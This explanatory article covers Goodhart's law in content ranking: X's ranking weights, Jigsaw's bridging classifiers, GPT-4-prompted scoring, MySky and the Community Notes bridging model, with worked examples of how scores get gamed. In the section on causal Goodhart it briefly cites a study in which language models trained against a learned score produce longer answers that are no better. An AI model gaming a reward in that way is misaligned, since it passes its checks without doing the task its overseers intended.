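# Goodhart's law and prosocial scores in content ranking

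## How feeds are ranked and what Goodhart's law says

Content ranking is the automatic ordering of posts, videos and comments on an online platform. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, so each user sees first whatever that user is most likely to click, like, share or watch. Some platforms and researchers also use a prosocial score, a number that stands in for a social good such as civility, exposure to varied sources or agreement between political opponents. A prosocial score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes or rewards it. For example, a score that identifies civil posts now may identify something else after a feed has promoted high-scoring posts for a year.

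### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

The ranker, the system that orders the posts, first gathers candidates. X (2026) describes its For You feed as a mix of posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere. The ranker then computes features for each candidate, such as whether this user has liked the author's posts before and whether similar users like posts of this sort (Shiffman, *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*). Machine-learning models use these features to estimate how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or report the post, among other actions. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

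In symbols, for a user *u* and a post *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = w₁·p₁(*u*, *i*) + w₂·p₂(*u*, *i*) + … + wₙ·pₙ(*u*, *i*)

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight the company has chosen for that action. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core ranker as typically a linear combination of this kind, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper draws on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms.

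X offers a real set of weights in its public ranking code, which it updated in August 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. A walk-through of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and for nearly every post the chance of a report is tiny. The sum does not include counts of past likes or reports, so the many readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. After computing the sum, the ranker marks down repeated posts by one author and multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. The weights have also changed since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a later reading of the same code, Mick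 lists a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with 0.5 and −43.2 in August.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a prosocial term is added to the sum. Suppose the ranker gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A town is arguing over closing its library, and three posts are candidates for the top of one resident's feed. One insults the councillors, one explains the budget, and one is a photograph of a dog.

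| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Engagement total | Civility score (0 to 1) | Total with civility weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Budget explanation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

When posts are ranked by engagement alone, the insult comes first and the explanation last. A platform can add a term λ·q(*i*) to the ranking score, where q is the civility score and λ its weight. Below a λ of about 0.29, the order does not change. At 0.5, the dog post ranks first and the insult last. The explanation ranks first only once λ passes 0.8. A platform that announces it ranks for civility therefore tells the public very little unless it also gives the weight. The dog post's top rank is also something of a warning, since its caption is civil only because it contains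 nothing to argue about.

### What the scores measure

Prosocial scores are based on different kinds of evidence. Some rate qualities of the text itself, such as toxicity or curiosity. A classifier, a model that reads a text and scores it for such a quality, can rate every post on a platform. Perspective API, a Google tool that rates comments for toxicity, is a well-known example. Scores based on the text are the same for every viewer. Cunningham and colleagues note that they may come from paid raters, classifiers trained on human labels, or hand-written rules.

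Other scores are based on who approves of a post rather than on its wording. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use the term "diverse approval" for support from people who would normally disagree with the author or with each other. Community Notes, the X programme in which volunteers attach corrections to posts, uses diverse approval to decide which notes to publish. Ranking that favours content with diverse approval is one form of bridging, which aims to help people relate across a divide.

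A score for diversity of sources depends on what else a person sees, so it varies between viewers. A platform might raise a conservative newspaper in the feed of someone who reads only liberal ones, and raise a liberal newspaper for someone who reads only conservative ones.

Civic engagement is the hardest of these goods to measure, because a thoughtful exchange about an election and a pile-on both consist of comments. Ovadya and Thorburn point to Facebook experiments with "diverse positive motifs", interaction patterns meant to identify good conversations and civic exchanges. Plain counts of interactions did worse. Facebook's 2018 ranking change had favoured posts that prompted conversation, but Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2021 the company had stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares.

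### The chain from goal to outcome

Whatever its type, a score does its work through a chain of steps:

social goal → written definition → human labels → classifier → ranking → behaviour → outcome

Take civility. The goal is something like people of opposed views being able to argue without contempt. Somebody turns that into an instruction, perhaps "mark comments that are rude or disrespectful". Raters apply the instruction to a few thousand comments, and a classifier learns to imitate their marks. The ranker adds the classifier's score to its sum. Readers then meet different posts, writers notice that different posts succeed, and both may change what they do. If everything holds, hostility between the groups falls. (A score built on diverse approval skips the raters and the classifier, but it still needs a definition of which groups count as opposed, and data on who belongs to them.)

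The written definition leaves out most of the goal. For example, a rule against rudeness allows a polite proposal to take away a neighbour's vote but flags the neighbour for swearing in reply. Ovadya and Thorburn think any definition simple enough for a person to understand will probably lose something this way. They also cite a study in which a single intervention lowered animosity between parties but raised support for partisan violence. Either could reasonably be used to measure division, but a platform that measured only animosity would have counted the intervention as a success.

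Labels and classifiers add further errors. Raters disagree, and translation alone can change how people answer a survey question. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of users' survey answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms found that the same model's performance varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

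In the ranking, the prosocial score competes with predicted engagement. Many of the workshop's participants had found that quality and predicted engagement conflict, so a small weight on the score changes little, as in the library example with weights below 0.29, while a large weight reduces activity on the platform, at least for a while.

Ranking for diversity of sources tends to fail at a later step. The ranker can work as its designers intended and show users more from the other side, while relations between the sides get worse because people become more committed to what they already believed. Ovadya and Thorburn describe this as a failure of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. They distinguish validity from reliability, the degree to which a score gives similar values in similar conditions. A classifier that engineers retrain every month may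 lack reliability, since a 0.8 in March may not mean the same as a 0.8 in April. Scale can also cause failure, since a post that helps one reader understand an opponent may not have that effect when ten million people see it.

This can happen without anyone cheating, though the score is being optimized throughout. Ovadya and Thorburn identify four levels of optimization in a ranking system. Designers choose what to predict and how to weight it, training makes the predictions more accurate, the ranker selects the posts with the highest totals, and users and creators change their behavior to get what they want. Companies may also use the same number to decide whether to launch a feature or whether a team has met its annual target.

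### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart wrote in 1975 about central banks. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had chosen monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern will usually break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

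Neither wording explains why the relationship should collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure M equals the goal G plus random error. Selecting for a high M then selects partly for a high G and partly for an error that happens to be high. The top of a civility ranking will include courteous posts, but also some deadpan sarcasm that the classifier misread. With the correlation of 0.2 from the survey models, and assuming normal distributions, a post two standard deviations above average on the predicted answer will on average be only 0.4 standard deviations above on the real one. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure escapes this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats it as the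 easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because the user of the measure can apply Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high value. This correction helps a feed less, because discounting every civility score by the same proportion leaves the posts in the same order of civility and has the same effect on the weighted sum as lowering λ.

How much harm the noise does depends on how often the error is very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top-scoring items, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, the correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher damages the goal. They call it weak Goodhart when the measure becomes useless and strong Goodhart when pursuing it becomes harmful. By their rough rule for heavy-tailed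 errors, a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with its goal is safe for choosing about the top half of the options, but not a smaller share. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's ranker keeps 50 posts out of a few thousand. The rule does not transfer directly to civility scores, however. A score confined between 0 and 1 has limited error, so strong Goodhart is less likely to arise this way than with scores that add up comments or shares, which have no upper limit.

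Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for extreme scores leads to cases where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary posts about a library closure, fewer insults may well go with better discussion. But if a feed selects only the posts with the highest civility scores, it fills with birthday greetings and posts about dogs, and discussion of the library disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen: the designers fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases, or the extreme cases follow a different relationship. They illustrate systematic error at the extremes with a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand.

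Causal Goodhart begins with an action by whoever is in charge of the measure. A civil tone and a good argument often occur together because both come from a writer who has taken some care. If the platform installs a tool that softens the wording of every draft before it is posted, civility scores rise but writers take no more care than before, so the score becomes a much weaker sign of a good argument. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, describes the same structure with length in place of civility. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

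Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two main versions. In the first, someone who already has a different goal learns what the measure is and exploits it. For example, a harasser discovers that the classifier misses contempt in formal language, and starts writing formally. In the second, the reward itself creates the behaviour. They call this the cobra effect, after the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A platform that paid for courteous replies to hostile posts would encourage similar behaviour, because one person with two accounts could write both the posts and the replies.

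### Failures with and without an opponent

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the fourfold scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional form does not seem to be something the original law was about. Both objections have some merit. A harasser who rewords insults to get a better score and a baker who posts dog pictures because they reach more people than bread are both responding to the score, but they have little else in common. A creator who responds by becoming more considerate is doing what the platform hoped for. "Gaming" is best kept for raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

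For anyone running a feed, it is more useful to sort failures by whether they depend on users responding to the score. Regressional and extremal errors are present on the first day, in posts by people who had never heard of the score. An engineer can find many of them before launch by scoring old posts and reading the highest-scoring ones. Causal failures do not show up in old posts because the platform's own intervention causes them, but a small trial of the intervention may reveal them. Gaming takes longer to appear because people have to notice what the ranker rewards and work out how to supply it, so posts written before the reward existed cannot show it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a broader version of this point when they call tests on fixed datasets very insufficient for algorithms that change their surroundings.

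X seems to have had the slower kind of failure with its reply weight, an engagement signal with no prosocial aim. According to Mick, the company introduced labels on 19 November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. Mick found that the final switch for this penalty was missing from the public code and could not confirm that the penalty was in force.

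## The case for ranking by the qualities of a post

The practical appeal of scoring text is that a model can do it as soon as a post goes up, before the post has any likes, votes or survey answers. The best-known proponents of this approach are Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, and Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They think a classifier can recognise qualities such as curiosity and compassion well enough for a ranker to promote the posts that have them.

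Readers' reactions may be a poor guide for ranking posts. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024), a Jigsaw study, argues that user surveys are sparse and that likes give a crude picture of what people value. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) adds that engagement data alone may not reveal hostility between parties. Removing the worst posts doesn't solve the problem either. One participant in the Jigsaw study described the comments under a political article as "unreasonably hateful", though all had passed the newspaper's moderation.

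### How Perspective API learned its bridging attributes

Jigsaw later supplemented Perspective API's toxicity score with experimental classifiers for "bridging attributes", qualities it associates with constructive conversation across a divide. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) list the definitions in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Reasoning means making specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking a follow-up question to better understand a person or idea. Compassion means showing concern or support for other people's feelings, and a personal story offers experience in support of a claim. Respect means showing deference or appreciation, or acknowledging the validity of another person. The rankers in that project also used a sixth attribute, affinity, for references to shared interests or outlooks.

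People find these qualities hard to label consistently. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) started with more than twenty candidate concepts and tried them on crowd workers in two pilot studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In the first pilot, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. Rewriting the definitions raised the range to 0.12–0.43, which is still low.

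The team then hired raters through a staffing agency, revised the definitions with them during training, and met them every week to discuss difficult comments. Seven raters labelled 11,973 reader comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Agreement on curiosity, measured by alpha, reached 0.63, compared with 0.19 in an older set of crowd labels, and agreement on respect was 0.49. Some of this improvement probably comes from the meetings, since people who regularly discuss their answers tend to converge. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures how closely a rater matches the others, not the quality of the labels.

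The raters' politics matter too, because the scores are supposed to help left and right get along. One rater identified as left of centre, and none as centrist or right of centre. Another comment from the raters was that it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics. These labels can't show whether conservatives hear condescension in remarks that progressives find respectful.

Jigsaw used labels from this project, along with ratings of comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, to fine-tune a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Saltz and colleagues explain such scores in their model card for three earlier classifiers. If six of ten raters tag a comment as constructive, its label is 0.6, and the classifier learns to predict that number from the text. A curiosity score of 0.8 therefore means that a reader would probably perceive curiosity in the comment,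 though its author may not be curious.

The classifiers do fairly well on test data. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random comment with the attribute above a random comment without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Stray and colleagues report 0.87 for reasoning and curiosity, 0.91 for compassion, 0.95 for personal story and 0.96 for respect. However, they dropped a classifier for nuance from their rankers after finding that it mostly picked up on comment length. A feed that used it would have rewarded long posts. This problem was not apparent from its AUC of 0.88, which was slightly better than the scores for reasoning and curiosity.

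### One post through both formulas

Stray and colleagues turned the attributes into two ranking formulas for a field experiment, in which Jigsaw helped to fund both of these versions. The first is a plain average:

bridging = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

The second subtracts two groups of unwanted qualities:

score = bridging − ½ · persuasion − ½ · toxicity

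"Persuasion" here means manipulative or divisive rhetoric. Its score is the average of three scores, for fearmongering, stereotyping and a merged category. The merged category is the average of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating people as inferior or as outsiders), which the team combined because their scores were strongly correlated. The toxicity score is the average of four classifiers, for general toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats.

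In the town that is arguing over its library, one resident writes: "I'm furious that the council cut the library's hours without asking anyone who uses it. My son learned to read there. Can someone who supports the cut tell me where the money is going?" Another writes: "Thank you to our wonderful library volunteers!" The scores below are invented, but the weights are the real ones.

| Attribute | Furious post | Thank-you post | Weight, first formula | Weight, second formula |
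|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Personal story | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Affinity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Compassion | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Respect | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Curiosity | 0.7 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Fearmongering | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Stereotyping | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Scapegoating | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Moral outrage | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −1/18 |
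| Alienation | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Toxicity | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Identity attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Insult | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| **Total, first formula** | **0.45** | **0.32** | | |
| **Total, second formula** | **0.30** | **0.32** | | |

The first formula ranks the furious post well ahead because it includes a story and a real question. The second subtracts 0.10 for persuasion and 0.05 for toxicity, and the post falls just behind the thank-you. If the author opened with "The council cut the library's hours" and the moral outrage score dropped to 0.2, the total would rise to 0.33 and the post would be ahead again, with the same complaint and question.

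The thank-you scores well mainly because the respect classifier defines respect broadly. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues defined respect as regard or courtesy toward views that differ from the author's own, which is close to what bridging requires. Stray and colleagues' definition also includes simple appreciation, so thanking volunteers counts as respect even though it doesn't bridge a divide.

Neither formula includes predicted engagement, but engagement still shaped the result because the experiment's browser extension could only reorder the first few dozen items that each platform's ranker had chosen. The extension also left in place any photo or video without text.

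### Scoring from a written definition

Building a classifier this way takes months of labelling. A faster method is to write down what to look for and ask an instruction-following language model to rate each post. Jia and colleagues call their version of this a "societal objective function", meaning a ranking goal taken from an established measure in social science.

The researchers began with a survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes. Its eight parts cover partisan animosity (hostility toward the other party), a wish to avoid that party's supporters, unwillingness to cooperate across party lines, distrust of other people, biased judgement of politicized facts, and support for partisan violence, undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates. They turned these parts into a codebook and rated 405 political posts by hand. Then they rewrote the codebook as eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's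 leading model at the time. Each prompt contains the name and definition of one part, a list of factors to check, and an instruction to rate the post from 1 to 3 and give a reason. The eight ratings sum to between 8 and 24, and the ranker moves posts with high totals down the feed.

The team used about half the posts to refine the prompts and kept 200 for testing. On those 200, GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals. That is much higher than the 0.2 that one platform reported for its predictions of users' survey answers, but predicting each user's answers is harder than applying a codebook to a text.

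Agreement was uneven across the eight parts. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity but −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices. Jia and colleagues attribute the low value to rarity, since the human raters had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on that part. The good overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model would detect a post calling for an election to be cancelled.

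The wording of that prompt also has a gap. A post gets a 1 if it has none of the listed factors, a 2 if it contains partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration but does not support undemocratic practices, and a 3 if it supports them and also contains name-calling and emotion. No rule covers a post that calmly recommends ignoring an election result. A model may well rate such a post high anyway, but the written definition does not require it to, and this is the kind of post a measure of tone is most likely to miss.

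The survey measures what people believe, while the prompt asks the model to estimate how far a post promotes such beliefs. Evidence that the survey works for people does not automatically apply to posts, so Jia and colleagues were right to test separately how the reordered feed affected readers.

Prompting still has a large practical advantage. A platform that finds a gap in its definition can rewrite a sentence, whereas Jigsaw's method would require it to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. But because prompts are easy to write, people can be tempted to skip checking the results. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, one ranker used GPT-4o-mini to rate how valuable each post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the team did not systematically validate the ratings. The rankers in that experiment also had only half a second to return a feed, so the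 large models scored posts in advance. Jia and colleagues suggest using a large model's ratings to train a smaller, cheaper one, but this would again produce a fixed classifier, trained on ratings from GPT-4 instead of human raters.

### MySky and the end of Perspective API

MySky is a feed on the social network Bluesky that ranks posts this way for ordinary users. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). The feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts have liked, posts by authors and on topics the user has engaged with before, and popular posts from elsewhere on the network. It then gives each post a predicted engagement score and a constructiveness score. The constructiveness score rises with reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and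 respect, and falls with generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity.

Users set the balance between the two scores with sliders, and a "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature explains why a post appeared. Each user thus picks the weight (λ in the earlier library example) that a platform would normally choose for everyone. This partly answers the complaint that engineers are imposing their own taste, although users still don't decide what counts as constructive. The sliders probably also limit the social effect, because people who enjoy outrage can turn engagement up.

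X, a large platform, has its own language model, Grok, but the weights in its public ranking code apply to predicted user actions, not to a language model's judgement of quality. X may still use such a judgement at another stage, such as choosing candidate posts.

MySky's constructiveness score builds on classifiers from Perspective API, which Jigsaw will close after 31 December 2026, without direct help for migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and its mission is moving to new challenges. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of shared measurement infrastructure for research on language and for evaluating language models.

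A feed that depends on the service can switch to a prompted language model, but that means adopting a new measure. A post that got 0.8 for curiosity from Jigsaw's classifier might get 0.5 from the replacement, and the old experimental results might not hold for a feed ranked by the new scores.

### Anger, blandness and the authors' response

The proponents of these scores deny that they want to favour pleasant posts about nothing, which is the obvious worry about all such scores. Tech and Social Cohesion insist that constructive does not mean bland, polite or free of conflict, and that anger and strong disagreement can both be constructive. Stray and colleagues want to make destructive conflict constructive, not eliminate it. They left the classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation out of their formula because these flagged too many constructive posts. The formula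 therefore does not penalise swearing directly, though a swear word may still raise a post's general toxicity score.

Some evidence supports prosocial scores. Saltz and colleagues showed 460 American news readers comment sections in different orders. Under a political opinion piece, readers found the comments more interesting when they were ranked by constructiveness or curiosity than when they appeared in the newspaper's own order (an average of about 2.6 versus 2.2 on a four-point scale). Under a list of New York restaurants, readers did not find the comments more interesting when they were ranked by curiosity, and one complained that nobody was giving any information. Some readers also found the constructive comments tiringly long. A single formula for a whole platform will therefore suit some subjects better than others, but the political result is evidence against the idea that these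 scores select for dullness.

Proponents can also point out that moral outrage has a weight of only 1/18 in the second formula. A post therefore loses at most 0.06 for outrage, which a moderately higher score for reasoning or curiosity offsets. However, an angry post will often lose points for scapegoating and insult too, as the furious post about the library did.

The classifiers cannot tell justified anger from unjustified anger. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues give "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity" as an example of moral outrage, yet plenty of people would applaud it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice, and recommend balancing several values so that no single one dominates. A ranker can also screen out trivial posts directly. One ranker in the experiment by Stray and colleagues used GPT-4o to score posts for frivolity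 and rejected any that scored 0.4 or higher. Such a filter would catch many of the dog photographs, but it adds another judgement that somebody has to define.

Proponents also expect authors to adapt to the ranking, and they count this as an advantage. Stray and colleagues suggest that if widely used rankers favoured constructive content, major creators, including journalists and politicians, might change what they produce. Partly for this reason, they expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. Saltz and colleagues propose testing nudges or rewards for people who write good comments.

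This expectation assumes that writing a more constructive post is the easiest way to get a higher score, which the formula gives some reason to doubt. If the furious resident added "I respect everyone who sees this differently" and the respect score went from 0.2 to 0.8, the total would rise by 0.10. Removing all moral outrage would raise it by less than half as much. The added sentence might be sincere and might lead to kinder replies, but it takes almost no effort to write and would fit equally well on any post.

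The classifiers were trained to recognize respect largely from examples written by people who had no score to gain by showing it. The experiment could not test what happens when writers can gain from a higher score, because it changed only what its 9,386 participants saw. The people who wrote the posts were still competing for places in the platforms' ordinary feeds.

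## The case for ranking by agreement between opposed groups

Some researchers think a prosocial score should depend on who approves of a post, because approval from people who usually dislike the author's posts is harder to manufacture than polite wording or a large number of votes. Anyone can add "I respect everyone who sees this differently" to a post in a few seconds. The best-known proponents are Aviv Ovadya, who set out the idea as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center; Luke Thorburn of King's College London; and the team behind Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter.

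### Bridging-based ranking

Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) starts from the idea that ranking systems determine what a society rewards, since attention brings money, power and status. He argues that ranking by engagement rewards people who create conflict, because humans pay attention to threats and enemies. A chronological feed favors whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking, as MySky does with its sliders, changes what those users read but probably does little to change what politicians and journalists gain by provoking people.

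Ovadya proposes instead to reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. Given two articles about immigration, the ranker would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other over the one that leaves them ranting. It could do this from patterns of reactions, without analysing the content. That would be an advantage over the text classifiers, which cannot assess a photograph without words and work poorly in languages with little training data.

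Proponents also expect this kind of approval to help persuade readers. Ovadya and Thorburn mention "surprising validation," in which a reader who sees an ally endorse an opponent's point may reconsider. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) applies the idea to corrections of false claims. A correction that wins diverse approval is acceptable to the people most likely to believe the claim, who are the people it needs to reach.

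The argument about manufacturing approval comes from the Community Notes team. In an ordinary vote, anyone with enough accounts can supply the votes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by Stanford and X researchers, point out that faking diverse agreement also requires accounts that appear to hold opposing views, and therefore some understanding of how people on the platform rate. (They go on to show that coordinated accounts can manage this, so the claim is only that it is harder.)

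### The Community Notes model

Community Notes does not ask its raters about their politics. They mark a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits this equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater intercept measures how generously one person rates, so it is high for someone who finds nearly everything helpful. The rater factor and note factor place the person and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. The product of the two factors is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the part of a note's rated helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint don't explain.

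The system estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best predict the actual ratings. It has no built-in definition of left and right, but two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with factors of opposite sign. Film recommendation services use the same kind of equation, but they rely mostly on the product because it predicts which films suit a particular viewer. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the team's original paper, instead uses the product to remove the effect of viewpoint and then scores each note by its intercept.

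X shows a note publicly when its intercept reaches about 0.40. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists further conditions, including a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 100 people rate a note on a post about the library closure. Ninety have a factor of −0.4 and rate it 1, while ten have a factor of +0.4 and rate it 0. For every rater, the global mean and rater intercept add to a baseline of 0.3. The example treats the rater factors as known and ignores regularization, a penalty that pulls the fitted numbers toward zero.

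The mean rating is 0.9. Birdwatch's first rule published notes when at least 84% of their ratings were helpful, so this one would have passed. The newer model in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' factors. The line is at 1 for a factor of −0.4 and at 0 for a factor of +0.4, so it is at 0.5 for a factor of zero. Subtracting the baseline of 0.3 leaves a note intercept of 0.2, and the note fails. If both groups had rated it 1, the line would be flat at 1, the intercept would be 0.7 and the note would pass.

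| Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Mean rating | Line at factor zero | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.25 | Fails |
| 90 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.75 | Fails on the factor |
| 90 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.38 | Passes |
| 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | Passes |
| 63 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | Just passes |

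Recruiting more supporters from the majority does not help. With 900 of them instead of 90, the mean rating rises to 0.99 but the line does not move. The note in the last row has the lowest mean in the table and would have failed the old 84% rule, but it passes because 70% of each group found it helpful.

Regularization makes the real system stricter, especially with notes that have few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

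note intercept = average residual × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and a residual is how much a rating exceeds what the other terms predict. The unanimous note has an average residual of 0.7. With ten ratings its intercept would be only 0.37, so it needs twelve to pass. Needing more ratings stops X from publishing a note because a few early raters happened to like it, but it also holds back notes that attract little attention. Laprevotte found that about a third of the 529,847 unpublished notes that met the core model's other conditions had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

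### Approval and engagement

People on both sides also react to posts that make them angry. Suppose 40% of the library's supporters and 40% of its opponents reply to the post that insults the councillors, the supporters to cheer and the opponents to swear at the author. A score equal to the lower of the two reply rates would be 0.4, and the post would appear to bridge the two groups very well. If 30% of supporters and 1% of opponents liked the post, the same formula applied to likes would give 0.01.

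A post can get diverse engagement because opposed groups are arguing over it, but diverse approval requires people on both sides to respond well to it. Ovadya and Thorburn ask only for "positive affect", which readers can feel toward an argument they think is wrong.

In practice the two may overlap more than this example suggests. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020, which found that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to have much higher quality, including more helpful and respectful language, than content engaging a politically uniform one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the Facebook test more narrowly, saying that comments with *positive* engagement from diverse audiences were much less likely to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence. Both descriptions are about comments, where likes are common and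 fairly easy to interpret, so the finding is weak support for counting angry replies to a post as a good sign.

Community Notes avoids most of this difficulty by asking people whether a note is helpful. A feed has no such question, and someone who dislikes a post usually scrolls past it, as does someone who finds it dull. Neither leaves a rating of 0. A platform that wants to rank posts by diverse approval has to either infer disapproval from a lack of response or survey people.

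Researchers have tried to get around this. CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, designed a ranker that combines the range of political views among a post's audience with the emotions in their responses, and moves down posts that draw toxic replies. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, one ranker had a language model rate posts on behalf of Republicans and Democrats, and replaced political and social posts with ones rated at least 3 for each party. That ranker is closer to a curiosity classifier than to Community Notes, because it predicted approval from a post's text instead of collecting ratings from people in both parties. An author who learned which wording the model rated highly could therefore raise a post's score without winning over anybody.

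### Safe topics

Ovadya and Thorburn themselves raise the problem that a feed could produce more diverse approval by promoting puppy videos, which are popular with both parties, without improving political discussion at all.

Community Notes does publish a larger share of notes on safe subjects. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.33 million notes and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, compared with 9.0% for COVID and vaccines, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Raters of every political persuasion dislike fraud, and among published notes, the words most typical of the political centre included "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a free distribution of cryptocurrency).

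These rates do not show that X rejects good notes on immigration, because those notes may be more partisan to begin with. Of all notes, 71% fall on their author's own side of the main divide, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Either way, the posts readers argue about most are less likely to carry a correction.

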